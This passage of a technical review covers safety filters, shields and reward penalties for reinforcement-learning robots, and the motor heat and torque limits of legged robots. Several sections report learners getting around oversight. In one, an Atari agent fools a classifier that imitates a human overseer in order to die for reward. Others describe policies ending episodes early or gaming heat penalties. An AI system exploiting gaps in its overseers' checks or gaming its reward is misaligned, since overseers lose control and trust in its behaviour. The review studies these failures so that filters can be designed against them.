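On the real drone, the return was up to 20% higher than for the policy trained with no filter or penalty. Most of that gain is possible without a filter, because a policy trained with only a fixed penalty for breaking limits came within about 1.5% of the best return. That policy flew more smoothly than any of the others. In simulation, training with a smaller violation penalty of 0.1 also gave a return of 210.

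The benefit was clearer during training. In the first simulator, policies without a filter broke a limit in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for policies with all three changes. The filter made each step take about five times as long to compute, but the best of these policies needed far fewer steps to learn. A more detailed simulator also ran the drone's internal software, which made every step slower, so the filter added only about 13% to the computing time per step.

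A strong enough penalty also made the policy less dependent on the filter. Without the filter, the simulated return fell to 31 for the policy trained with α = 1, but stayed at 211 for α = 10. Both policies still broke limits when they flew without it.

### When a penalty makes the policy too cautious

With α = 100, the drone's commands were smoothest, but its simulated return fell back almost to that of the policy trained without a filter or penalty. The same trade-off was sharper in the building task. Markgraf and colleagues found that TD3 triggered about 17 overrides per episode without a penalty and none with a penalty weight of 1, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The policy avoided overrides by also giving up actions that the filter would have allowed.

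How much a penalty helps depends on where the best action lies. In the pendulum task, the upright position is well inside the safe set, so the best action is usually safe. Without a penalty, A2C got stuck on this task, with 170 overrides per episode and a return of −177. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 cut the overrides to less than one per episode and raised the return to −25. But the right weight was hard to find, and a weight of 2 gave a return of −156.

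In the obstacle task, the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, so the best action is usually right at the limit. A2C had its best return, −19.5, with no penalty. Penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 lowered the return to −22, −41, −50 and −56. Overrides also rose, from 57 to 100 per episode. The penalty depends on the size of corrections rather than their number, so the policy may have learned to trigger many small ones.

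Designers can avoid tuning a penalty by putting a gentler layer in front of the harsh one. In an experiment by Thumm and colleagues, a robot arm worked near a moving person, and its shield made an emergency stop whenever it could not confirm that the next movement was safe. The gentler layer checked each proposed movement in full before it began. If the movement could lead to a stop, one version of the layer tried random alternatives until one passed, and another shortened the movement. Both versions cut emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. An algorithm that automatically adjusts the penalty to meet a target number of stops failed on this task, even after extensive tuning.

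The random version was less effective among the dense obstacles of another benchmark, where it often found no safe alternative. The new layer reduces only emergency stops, and the policy behind it can still propose unsafe actions as often as before.

### Pulling the policy towards the corrected action

Another remedy adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of changing the reward. One such term, the distance loss in the table of TD3 results, is the squared distance between the proposal and the filtered action. For the cart, it pulls a proposal of +2 towards 0, even though the filter's gradient is zero.

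The pull stops at the limit and doesn't account for later corrections. If the cart coasts now, it uses up its whole margin, and if the policy proposes coasting again at the next step, the layer will correct it by 2 m/s². A penalty in the reward can teach the policy to brake earlier, because the return includes that later penalty. Markgraf and colleagues accounted for later corrections in the filter-in-policy version by adding a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the total of all future penalties. The critic did better than the distance loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, but worse on the obstacle task, where the best actions are at the limit anyway.

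The distance loss was also easier to tune in some cases. On the pendulum with A2C, it gave returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four strengths, while returns with the reward penalty ranged from −25 to −156.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used a similar loss with PPO on a simulated Unitree Go2. Their filter relies on a group of networks that predict whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next 25 steps, or half a second. It approximates the safety condition as a single linear limit, a·u ≥ c, so it can compute the correction directly:

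executed = proposed + a · max(0, c − a·proposed) / (‖a‖² + σ²/k)

Here σ measures how much the networks disagree, and k sets how strictly the filter applies an uncertain prediction. When σ is zero, the filter makes the ordinary minimal-change correction. When the networks disagree, it makes only part of that correction. For the cart, with σ²/k equal to a quarter of ‖a‖², a proposal of +2 would become +0.4 instead of 0, and +1 would become +0.2. Different proposals then lead to different actions again, which removes the aliasing, but the executed action is no longer safe.

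The trained robot stayed up more often under noisy commands, pushes and uneven ground than one trained with plain PPO or with a learned barrier filter that predicts only one step ahead. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added loss from that of the longer prediction. Extending the prediction to 50 steps made the networks harder to train and the filter too cautious, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate.

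### Filter and penalty together

*CBF-RL* uses a filter during training along with a penalty that has two parts. With v as the proposed velocity and h as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the method adds to the reward

min(∇h·v + λh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

where v_safe is the filtered velocity, λ sets how fast the robot may approach, and σ is now a fixed scale. The first part measures how far the proposal misses the barrier condition. The second compares the proposal with the filter's correction and can never fall below −1, which keeps large corrections from swamping the task reward. It is also nearly flat for large corrections. With σ = 0.5, corrections of 1 and 2 units cost 0.98 and 1.00, so a policy far past the limit gets its direction almost entirely from the first part.

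The method's developers tested each ingredient by steering a simulated point robot through 1,000 random obstacle courses:

| Training | Reached the goal with filter | Reached the goal without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The penalty hardly affects success while the filter stays on, but it accounts for almost all of the improvement when the filter is removed after training. Training with the filter as well then adds less than one percentage point to the success rate, though this advantage grew to about four points when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The filter also prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

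On a real Unitree G1, a policy trained with both ingredients climbed steps 30 cm high, while a policy trained with neither caught its feet on them. The robot also steered around obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. These tests didn't include a policy trained with only one ingredient, so they don't show how much each contributed on the real robot.

### Training through the filter without a penalty

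Zhang and colleagues leave safety out of the policy's reward entirely. In their method, FAITH, PPO updates the policy from the task reward alone, with the filter held fixed during each update. Between updates, the filter learns from stored experience by minimising

‖executed − proposed‖² + w·max(0, predicted harm + margin)

The policy therefore doesn't have to balance task and safety, but the filter still does, and someone has to choose the weight w. Results were less sensitive to this choice than to the reward penalties above. On the simple system with two position limits, halving or doubling the standard weight gave almost the same return and kept at least 99.99% of episodes safe. At a quarter of the standard weight, almost no episode was safe.

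The filter also needs examples of danger, which become rare as the policy improves. So for part of the training, a separate policy trained to minimise harm controls the robot to collect experience. Without that experience, the average share of safe episodes on the simple system fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs.

Behaviour learned without a penalty can still be cautious. In simulated tests where a push threatened to send a humanoid into a protected area, FAITH kept the robot out in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 21.5% without a filter. Its return was 80, against 123 without a filter, because the robot often fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance. A simple barrier filter was nearly as safe, at 84.5%, with a return of 116. In demonstrations on a real G1, the robot recovered from a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong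 one, but the team did not measure how reliably it did so.

Training through a filter without a penalty worked almost perfectly for PPO on the simple system, but A2C failed on the pendulum under similar conditions. The tasks differed as well as the algorithms. The simple system's reward peaks beyond the position limits, so the best safe policy runs right up to a limit. A policy that keeps pushing past that limit loses no reward, because the filter turns its excessive proposals into the best safe action. On the pendulum, the best action is usually well inside the safe range, and pushing against the filter keeps the policy from finding it.

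A designer can therefore often omit the penalty when the task itself draws the robot to the limit and the filter is permanent. The policy may then push against the filter throughout its working life, so the filter's limit has to be in the right place.

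## Do learners find gaps in the layer or trigger it on purpose?

A policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions gives its filter many chances to make a mistake, and training reinforces any action wrongly let through that raises the return. In games and simulations, learners have got past filters this way, usually because the filter was a learned classifier or relied on a simplified model. Some have also learned to end an episode early because continuing would have brought a larger penalty. But several experiments that gave a learner a chance to exploit a filter found no sign that it did.

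### The Road Runner exploit

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to keep agents that play Atari games from ever making certain mistakes, even during training. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, blocked dangerous actions and substituted safe ones. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of the training.

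In Road Runner, where the player flees a coyote, the forbidden outcome was losing a life on level 1. This is easy to avoid, but unprotected agents often learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than they can on the harder level 2. An agent could therefore score more by dying in any way that the Blocker failed to recognise.

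An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The researchers presume that this unusual position fooled the classifier. The death rate had also jumped a few times earlier, but the score fell each time, so those jumps look like ordinary errors rather than exploits.

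The team went back to the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The figure for the early Blocker averages in the long quiet period, so it understates how badly the Blocker was performing by the end. The corrected version still allowed one death per 10,000 frames. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether those deaths were accidents or came from a rarer exploit.

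### Why past error rates are misleading

Engineers usually estimate a classifier's error rate on data they have already collected. A learner shifts the cases the classifier has to judge towards those where the classifier's errors increase the learner's reward.

Suppose an agent can die in 1,000 different ways, all equally common in the test data, and the classifier misses one of them. Its measured error rate is 0.1%. Suppose also that dying earns points, that a blocked attempt earns nothing, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the one method that works. After n rounds, that method's share of all attempts is

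2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999)

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts the classifier misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A classifier ten times as accurate, with one miss in 10,000, would delay this process by only three or four rounds.

Real training is less regular, and it produces this effect only under two conditions. The learner has to stumble on the gap at least once, which may be why the Road Runner exploit took 16 million frames to appear. Exploiting the gap also has to earn more reward than behaving safely. If a crash ends a drive that would have kept earning reward, training steers the policy away from the filter's errors, and the filter may do better in use than it did in testing.

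### Why the Pong classifier held

In Pong, the researchers forbade the agent to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented every violation by the agent it had trained on and by agents of other designs. It even worked on an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how varied the dangers are. In Pong, whether an action is dangerous depends only on the paddle's height, and 120 examples of dangerous actions were enough to teach the rule. In Road Runner, the coyote can catch the player in many places, and the training frames did not cover them all.

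The reward also differed, because ordinary Pong gives no points for entering the zone, so an agent that found a gap in the Blocker would have gained nothing. The agent that sought the zone had learned to do so in a modified game, and it went on to master Pong under the Blocker. The result is good evidence that the classifier covered the zone, but weaker evidence that it would keep blocking an agent that searched for gaps for a long time and was rewarded each time it got through.

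Even without such a reward, the agent kept proposing forbidden actions while it continued to learn. After mastering Pong, it still attempted a violation about once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off learning and had the policy always choose its most likely action. They concluded that the network was periodically forgetting what it had learned about the zone.

Closing gaps by labelling more examples also becomes harder as the agent improves. The time a person needs is

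seconds per frame × frames per dangerous attempt × dangerous attempts needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it made only one dangerous attempt in about 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

### Learned filters in unfamiliar situations

Many newer filters predict danger from camera images. A latent safety filter uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. The world model also predicts how an action would change the latent state. A second network uses the latent state to estimate whether failure has become unavoidable.

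Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compared such a filter with an exact solution for a simulated car. The filter rated about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe, or 0.3% of all states. In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 trials. Even in theory, the filter's assurance extends only to what the training data covers.

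Missing data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When the team trained the car's world model on data without right turns, the filter rated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could have prevented a collision. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the more dangerous case, in which their world model had no data on a car entering one of the forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe.

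To counter this, they trained several networks to predict the next latent state and treated strong disagreement among their predictions as a failure to avoid. They tested this filter in 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Failed | Neither failed nor finished | Share of steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
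| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with disagreement check | 20% | 8% | 38% |

These failures are not exploits, because the policy trained without the filter and was never rewarded for triggering its mistakes. The plain filter prevented only about a quarter of the failures, even though its training data came from the same policy. A learner that was rewarded for exploiting the filter's errors would find one quickly.

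Because of how they learn, these filters can also be weakest on the actions they most need to judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that the safety network learns mostly from the actions of a cautious backup policy. In the paper's example of a robot handling a bag, the backup policy may never grasp the bag, so the network learns little about dragging it along the table, which the task policy may propose.

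A policy that proposes actions far from the safe ones can make its filter less accurate. Ju and colleagues point out that their filter uses a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as that distance grows. Partly for this reason, they added a loss that pulls proposals towards the corrected action.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This could help when a policy drifts into a region the world model predicts badly. But the filter can react only after some errors have occurred, and its formal guarantee covers only the allowance for prediction error, not the robot's overall safety.

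### Experiments that found no exploitation

A direct test for exploitation is to freeze a learned filter and train a new policy through it, with a reward that favours crossing the limit. Zhang and colleagues did this with their simple system, where the reward is highest beyond the two position limits. The new policies stayed safe in 99.98% of episodes on that system, and in every episode on a second benchmark, in which a simulated car drives in circles.

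This is the best evidence here that a learned filter can withstand a learner that stands to gain from getting around it, but the system has only two state variables, position and velocity, which leaves few places for a gap. The team trained three policies per method and evaluated the safest of three late checkpoints from each run, which could hide an exploit that appeared in only one or two of those checkpoints.

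On the simple system, training the filter with a quarter of the usual weight on safety left almost no episodes safe and raised the policy's average return from −220.6 to −208.2. On the car benchmark, the same change left 95% of episodes safe and did not raise the return. A flaw in the filter was therefore much more damaging where breaking the limit increased the return.

Another experiment suggests that a policy adapted to its filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated drifting car at first needed heavy corrections and still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. Later in training, the filter corrected it less often and episodes lasted longer. The longer episodes suggest that the car was driving better rather than exploiting a gap in the filter, though the study was not designed to look for gaps.

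Published exploits can't show how common the problem is either. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one of a system getting around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

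A policy can also learn behavior that would exploit a gap in the layer without having found one. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a wheeled robot in simulation behind a barrier filter. The network that estimated future returns gave high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot was facing its goal. With the filter off, the robot drove through the obstacle's area, both in simulation and in trials on a real robot. The policy depended on the filter to avoid the obstacle, so any filter failure on that route could lead directly to a collision.

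### Gaps in models and physical limits

Filters that aren't neural networks can also have gaps. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield estimates the risk of each action over only a fixed number of future steps. The crossroads test environment has two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In the gravity environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

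| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 125 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 5.21 | 2.7% |

In the crossroads environment, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead gave no more protection than having no shield, because too little of the danger fell within that range. The gap was on the highest-reward route, so the learner didn't need a lucky discovery like the one in Road Runner. In the other three environments, looking further ahead made little difference to safety.

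These shields also estimate their probabilities from the learner's experience, so the learner indirectly influences those estimates. In a test of aircraft collision avoidance, the learner visited high-reward states more often, so the shield had more precise estimates for them. The shield assumed the worst about less familiar states, so it rated the high-reward ones as safer by comparison. The resulting policy was slightly riskier and better rewarded than one trained with a shield that knew the true probabilities.

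Fixed physical limits have few gaps of this kind. A torque clamp applies the same bound everywhere, so an excessive command can't get through even in an unusual posture. A policy can still cause harm with permitted torques, or through a quantity that the clamp doesn't limit. Engineers can look for such omissions by listing the quantities each limit covers. With a learned filter, they also have to check where it misclassifies the dangers it was built to detect.

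A barrier formula can fall between these cases. The lax filter in Zhang and colleagues' test was a fixed formula, but it ignored the braking limit, so its error affected every fast approach to a position limit.

### When a trip pays

A trip that ends the episode also ends any further losses. Suppose a policy loses c points at every step, with a discount factor of γ and no time limit. Carrying on costs c/(1 − γ) in total, so a trip with a one-off penalty P is the better choice whenever

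P < c / (1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100, so triggering an emergency stop would raise the return even with a seemingly severe penalty of 50.

Hamilton and colleagues guarded against this problem in their pendulum task, where an episode ends as soon as the pendulum tilts more than 1 radian. They added 5 to the usual reward:

r = 5 − (θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the control input. Without the 5, the reward is never positive. A policy that kept the pendulum up for 200 steps at an average cost of 0.5 would score −100, while one that let it fall after 10 steps at an average cost of 1 would score −10. With the 5 added, the scores become 900 and 40.

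The researchers added the constant in every pendulum run, so their results don't show whether agents would have exploited the original reward. The PPO agents probably could not have, because their listed discount factor for this task was 0. Only the immediate reward counted, so they gained nothing by ending the episode. The SAC agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so the constant could matter for them.

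*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the loophole in plots of the total reward for different movements of a simulated inverted pendulum. When the rewards are negative and a fall ends the episode, a false optimum appears where the pendulum falls as soon as possible. A constant bonus for staying up removes this optimum. According to the paper, earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough, although many benchmarks already included such a bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, still adds a constant survival reward for this purpose.

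The loophole can also appear when nobody has chosen a negative reward. Some imitation-learning algorithms infer a reward from demonstrations, and *DERAIL* (2020) notes that many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to any state that ends the episode. This gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early if the inferred rewards are negative and to prolong it if they are positive. Either bias can make an algorithm look skilled on a task that happens to reward the same behavior.

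Another version arises in training methods that treat a broken limit as a partial termination and scale down the reward at that step. If a violation halves the reward, a bonus of 2 falls to 1, as intended, but a penalty of −2 also shrinks to −1. For a hard limit, the penalty disappears. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, identified this problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They replaced the penalties for high power use, jerky movement and poor stability with bonuses that are never negative, so a violation always reduces the reward.

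### When avoiding the trip costs too much

If rewards are mostly positive, ending an episode acts as a heavy penalty and can make the policy too cautious. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The developers added a bonus for keeping forward speed within a given range.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes a more extreme result. An expert could stop the robot, which ended the episode, and the researchers set the extra reward for interventions to zero. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped at all costs, and its success rate collapsed. Their remedy was to record each stop as a truncation, which means that the episode ends but the learner still counts the estimated value of the next state:

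- termination: target = r
- truncation: target = r + γ · V(next state)

With truncation, a stop doesn't remove future losses or rewards from the learner's estimates. But if a stop always ends the episode, the learner never sees what would have followed, so its value estimate, V, may be little more than a guess.

Letting a training episode continue after a collision can cause a different problem. In a simulation by Guerrier and colleagues, the robot kept losing points while it remained in the obstacle. Without a barrier filter during training, it never learned to reach its goal.

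The documented cases of learners ending episodes or losing lives for reward come from games and simulations, not from real robots triggering their own emergency stops. The Road Runner case also shows that a survival bonus doesn't always remove the incentive to die. The agent's rewards were positive, but dying let it earn more by returning it to a place where points were easy to earn. A robot could face the same incentive if workers carried it back to an easy part of its course after every stop and its total reward kept accumulating across stops.

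## What happens when the limit is heat or torque on a real robot?

Thermal cutoffs and torque limits are among the simplest reflex layers, and researchers have tested learned policies against both on real robots. Motors warm up too slowly for overheating to show up during training, so a policy trained without regard to heat can trigger the cutoff within minutes. When designers turn the heat limit into a reward that responds quickly, policies learn gaits that stay below it. Torque limits act immediately, and a policy trained without them can learn to rely on torque that the real motors can't produce.

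### Why motors overheat and training misses it

The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current, and the current heats the windings in proportion to its square. Doubling the torque therefore produces four times the heat. For the hip and thigh motors of the Unitree Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured

heat in watts = 0.494 · (torque in N·m)²

A simple model treats one motor as a lump of metal that loses heat to the air:

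C · dT/dt = P − g · (T − T_air)

Here P is the heat produced per second, C is the heat needed to warm the motor by 1 °C, and g is the heat lost per second for each degree above the air temperature. The motor stops warming at T_air + P/g, when it loses heat as fast as it produces it. The time constant C/g is the time the motor takes to complete about 63% of its temperature rise.

According to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 W warms a Go2 motor by about 0.5 °C in 20 seconds but raises its final temperature by about 20 °C. So g is 10/20, or 0.5 W per degree. Almost none of the extra heat escapes in the first 20 seconds, so 200 joules produce the 0.5 °C rise, and C is about 400 joules per degree. The time constant is 400/0.5 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

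The table applies this model to a motor that starts at 25 °C in a 25 °C room, with a cutoff at 86 °C.

| Steady torque | Heat | Warming in 20 s | Final temperature if nothing stops it | Time until the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N·m | 18 W | 0.9 °C | 61 °C | Never |
| 8 N·m | 32 W | 1.6 °C | 88 °C | 45 minutes |
| 10 N·m | 49 W | 2.4 °C | 124 °C | 13 minutes |

After 20 seconds, a typical length for a training episode, the motor at 10 N·m is only 1.5 °C warmer than the one at 6 N·m. The motor at 10 N·m will trip in 13 minutes and the other never will, but the episode ends too early to show this. Longer episodes would hardly help, because discounting would reduce the effect of such a distant trip to almost nothing. Standard simulators also don't model motor temperature, so most policies train without any thermal cutoff.

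Real motors get hotter than the model predicts because friction, electronics and neighbouring motors add heat. The resistance of copper also rises with temperature, so the same torque produces about 24% more heat at 86 °C than at 25 °C.

Uneven loads are especially harmful because heat grows with the square of torque. In this model, two motors that carry 6 N·m each never trip. If one carries 10 N·m and the other 2 N·m, the total torque is the same, but the more heavily loaded motor shuts the robot down after 13 minutes. Better cooling raises g and lowers the final temperature. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, though liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power consumption.

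### Rewarding a low final temperature

A motor takes many minutes to reach its final temperature, but a program can predict that temperature from about a second of walking. Ségas and colleagues used these predictions to train a policy that never receives a temperature reading.

The heat model has 13 nodes, one for each of the twelve joint motors and one for the robot's body. Each motor gains heat from its windings, friction and its electronics. It loses heat to the air and exchanges heat with the body and neighbouring motors. The strongest thermal link is between the thigh and calf motors, which sit side by side.

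The team fitted the model's 22 parameters to two runs of over four hours each on one robot. Temperatures alone can't determine all the parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and cooling rate would leave the predicted temperatures unchanged. So the team also measured the power drawn from the battery. A fit to temperatures alone put the robot's idle power at 18 W, but the measured value was 44 W. On 21 further runs, some with a second robot and some with loads of up to 10 kg, the complete model's average error was below 1 °C.

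At the final temperatures, every dT/dt is zero, and the model becomes 13 linear equations that a computer can solve in microseconds. During training, the program solves them at every step, using torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second. It then converts each motor's predicted final temperature T_i into a score:

x_i = max(0, (T_i − 40) / 40)

A motor heading for 40 °C or less scores 0, and one heading for 80 °C scores 1. The penalty combines the twelve scores:

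penalty = [(x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12]^(1/20)

The high exponent makes the hottest motors dominate the penalty. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 60 °C, the average score is 0.54 but the penalty is 0.88. If all twelve are heading for 61.7 °C, the same average temperature, the penalty is 0.54. A penalty on the single hottest motor would also favour the even load, but it would give the policy no signal about a motor that was almost as hot.

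### Loopholes in a heat penalty

A policy could reduce a badly designed heat penalty without cooling the robot's hottest motors. Walking faster increases the airflow over the motors, which carries away more heat. In the Go2 model, front-leg motors at a given temperature lose about 11% more heat to the air at 1.5 m/s than at 1 m/s. If the penalty used the robot's measured speed, a policy could reduce the penalty by moving faster than commanded. To prevent this kind of reward hacking, Ségas and colleagues used the commanded speed, which the policy can't change.

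They also rejected a penalty on differences between motor temperatures. A policy could reduce this penalty by heating the cool motors to match the hot ones.

Errors in the heat model could create further loopholes. When the team left out the heat that depends on joint speed, the model's predictions became noticeably worse. A policy trained with that simpler model could still have overheated the motors by replacing torque with fast joint movement.

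### How much of the gain comes from predicting heat?

Carrying a 5 kg load, the robot reached its motor temperature cutoff after 19 minutes under the conventional policy. Under the heat-aware policy, it carried the same load for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the cutoff. The room was 4 °C warmer during the longer run, so conditions favoured the conventional policy.

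The conventional policy crouched, while the heat-aware one stood on straighter legs, which takes less torque at the calf. The team removed the usual reward for body height because the heat penalty produced a tall stance by itself.

However, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of predicting temperatures. In simulation, with the same load and a room at 30 °C, the conventional policy's hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C. A stronger penalty on squared torque, with no heat model, reduced this to 80 °C, and the heat penalty reduced it to 72 °C. A heat penalty weighted half as heavily did no better than the torque penalty.

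The torque penalty might therefore have narrowly avoided the 86 °C cutoff. The heat-aware policy's gait on the real robot implied a final temperature 4.6 °C higher than in simulation, and a similar error would have brought the torque-penalty policy to about 85 °C. The team didn't test the torque-penalty policy on the robot.

The heat-aware policy kept most of its ability on rough ground. In simulation, its speed error on stairs was 18–19% larger than the conventional policy's, or about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s, but it stayed on course better on uphill slopes. On a real factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp, the conventional policy overheated after 25 laps without a load. The heat-aware policy completed 47 laps on one battery, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

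### Policies that receive temperature readings

Other teams include motor temperatures in the policy's input, so the policy can change the robot's behaviour as it warms up. In *Olaf* (2025), Müller, Knoop and colleagues describe an 89 cm walking robot of the Disney character. Its small neck motors support a heavy head inside a costume. When a policy trained without a heat reward had the robot look upward and slowly turn its head, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to prevent damage.

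They then trained a policy with a penalty for breaking the condition

dT/dt ≤ λ · (T_max − T)

This is a barrier condition like those in safety filters, but it only affects the reward and doesn't block any action. With T_max = 80 °C and λ = 0.312 per second, it allows a motor at 70 °C to warm by up to 3.1 °C per second. The limit falls to 0.3 °C per second at 79 °C and to zero at 80 °C.

With this policy, the neck motor settled at about 77 °C in a one-hour test of the same movement. As the motor approached its limit, the robot moved its head towards a level position, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. The head followed its intended motion slightly less closely.

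This problem was easier to learn than most because the neck motors heat up quickly. Their time constant in the fitted heat model is only about 26 seconds, so a strenuous posture noticeably raises their temperature within seconds.

Qian and colleagues applied the same condition to the Unitree A1, whose leg motors take minutes to overheat. Because a 20-second episode barely changes the motors' temperature, the team started episodes with the motors at random temperatures, up to 10 °C above a limit of 60 °C. They also added loads and steady pushes to the simulation, since an unloaded robot rarely gets that hot.

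Ségas and colleagues object that the rate of heating depends on the starting temperature as well as the gait. In the one-motor model, a gait that needs 6 N·m warms the motor by about 0.04 °C per second at 25 °C but not at all at 61 °C. The same gait can therefore receive different rewards in different episodes.

The reward still worked on the real A1, extending its walk with a 3 kg load from about 7 minutes to about 27, when the battery ran out. The robot held its body higher and at a steeper pitch, so the same joint torque supported more weight. The exact gain is uncertain because the team couldn't match the starting temperatures of the two outdoor runs. Although the policy took motor temperature as an input, it kept this posture even when the motors were cool.

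Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to fix this by dividing the work between two networks. They first trained a walking policy with no heat reward and froze it. A second policy, which receives the motor temperatures, then learned a correction:

target angles = default angles + walking policy's output + correction

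One penalty discourages heating, especially in hot motors, and another discourages large corrections. The correction therefore stays small while the motors are cool.

An A1 carrying a 3 kg load was tested on a 650 m outdoor route over slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. With the walking policy alone, a motor overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway through. With the correction, the robot finished in about 13 minutes and no motor reached 50 °C. This is good evidence that small early corrections can prevent overheating on mixed ground, but it doesn't show how the real robot behaves close to the 60 °C limit.

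The team also trained a single policy to handle both walking and heat. When they added the heat penalty on rough terrain, the policy stood still. They had to finish its training on nearly flat ground to get it to walk, which may partly explain why it fell on the stairs of the outdoor route.

### A learned gait that ran cooler than the maker's

Gaits that weren't learned can overheat a robot too. The wheeled Go2-W tripped its thermal limit in several runs under its maker's controller, and Matsuzawa and colleagues traced the problem to the hips. The wheels can't steer, and the legs gradually spread outward while the wheels stay on the ground, so the hip motors have to work harder. These motors also sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly.

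The team trained a policy that lifts its legs alternately about every half second, which lets them return to their original position. In a test at 1 m/s in 28 °C weather, the maker's controller tripped after 34 minutes. The learned policy ran for 51 minutes, and its hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C. The average squared torque of one motor of each type, in N²·m², shows how the load changed:

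| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's | 20.5 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 40.3 |
| Learned | 7.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 46.3 |

The learned gait's total squared torque was 15% higher, but it spread the load over motors that cool more easily. A penalty on total squared torque would have favoured the manufacturer's gait, which overheated the robot. This supports Ségas and colleagues' choice to penalise the hottest motors instead of the total.

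The learned policy also completed six outdoor runs of 2.8 km, each lasting over an hour, without overheating. The manufacturer's controller had overheated after 36 and 26 minutes on the same course. This comparison is less fair because the learned policy ran in cooler air, at 7–13 °C rather than 25–27 °C.

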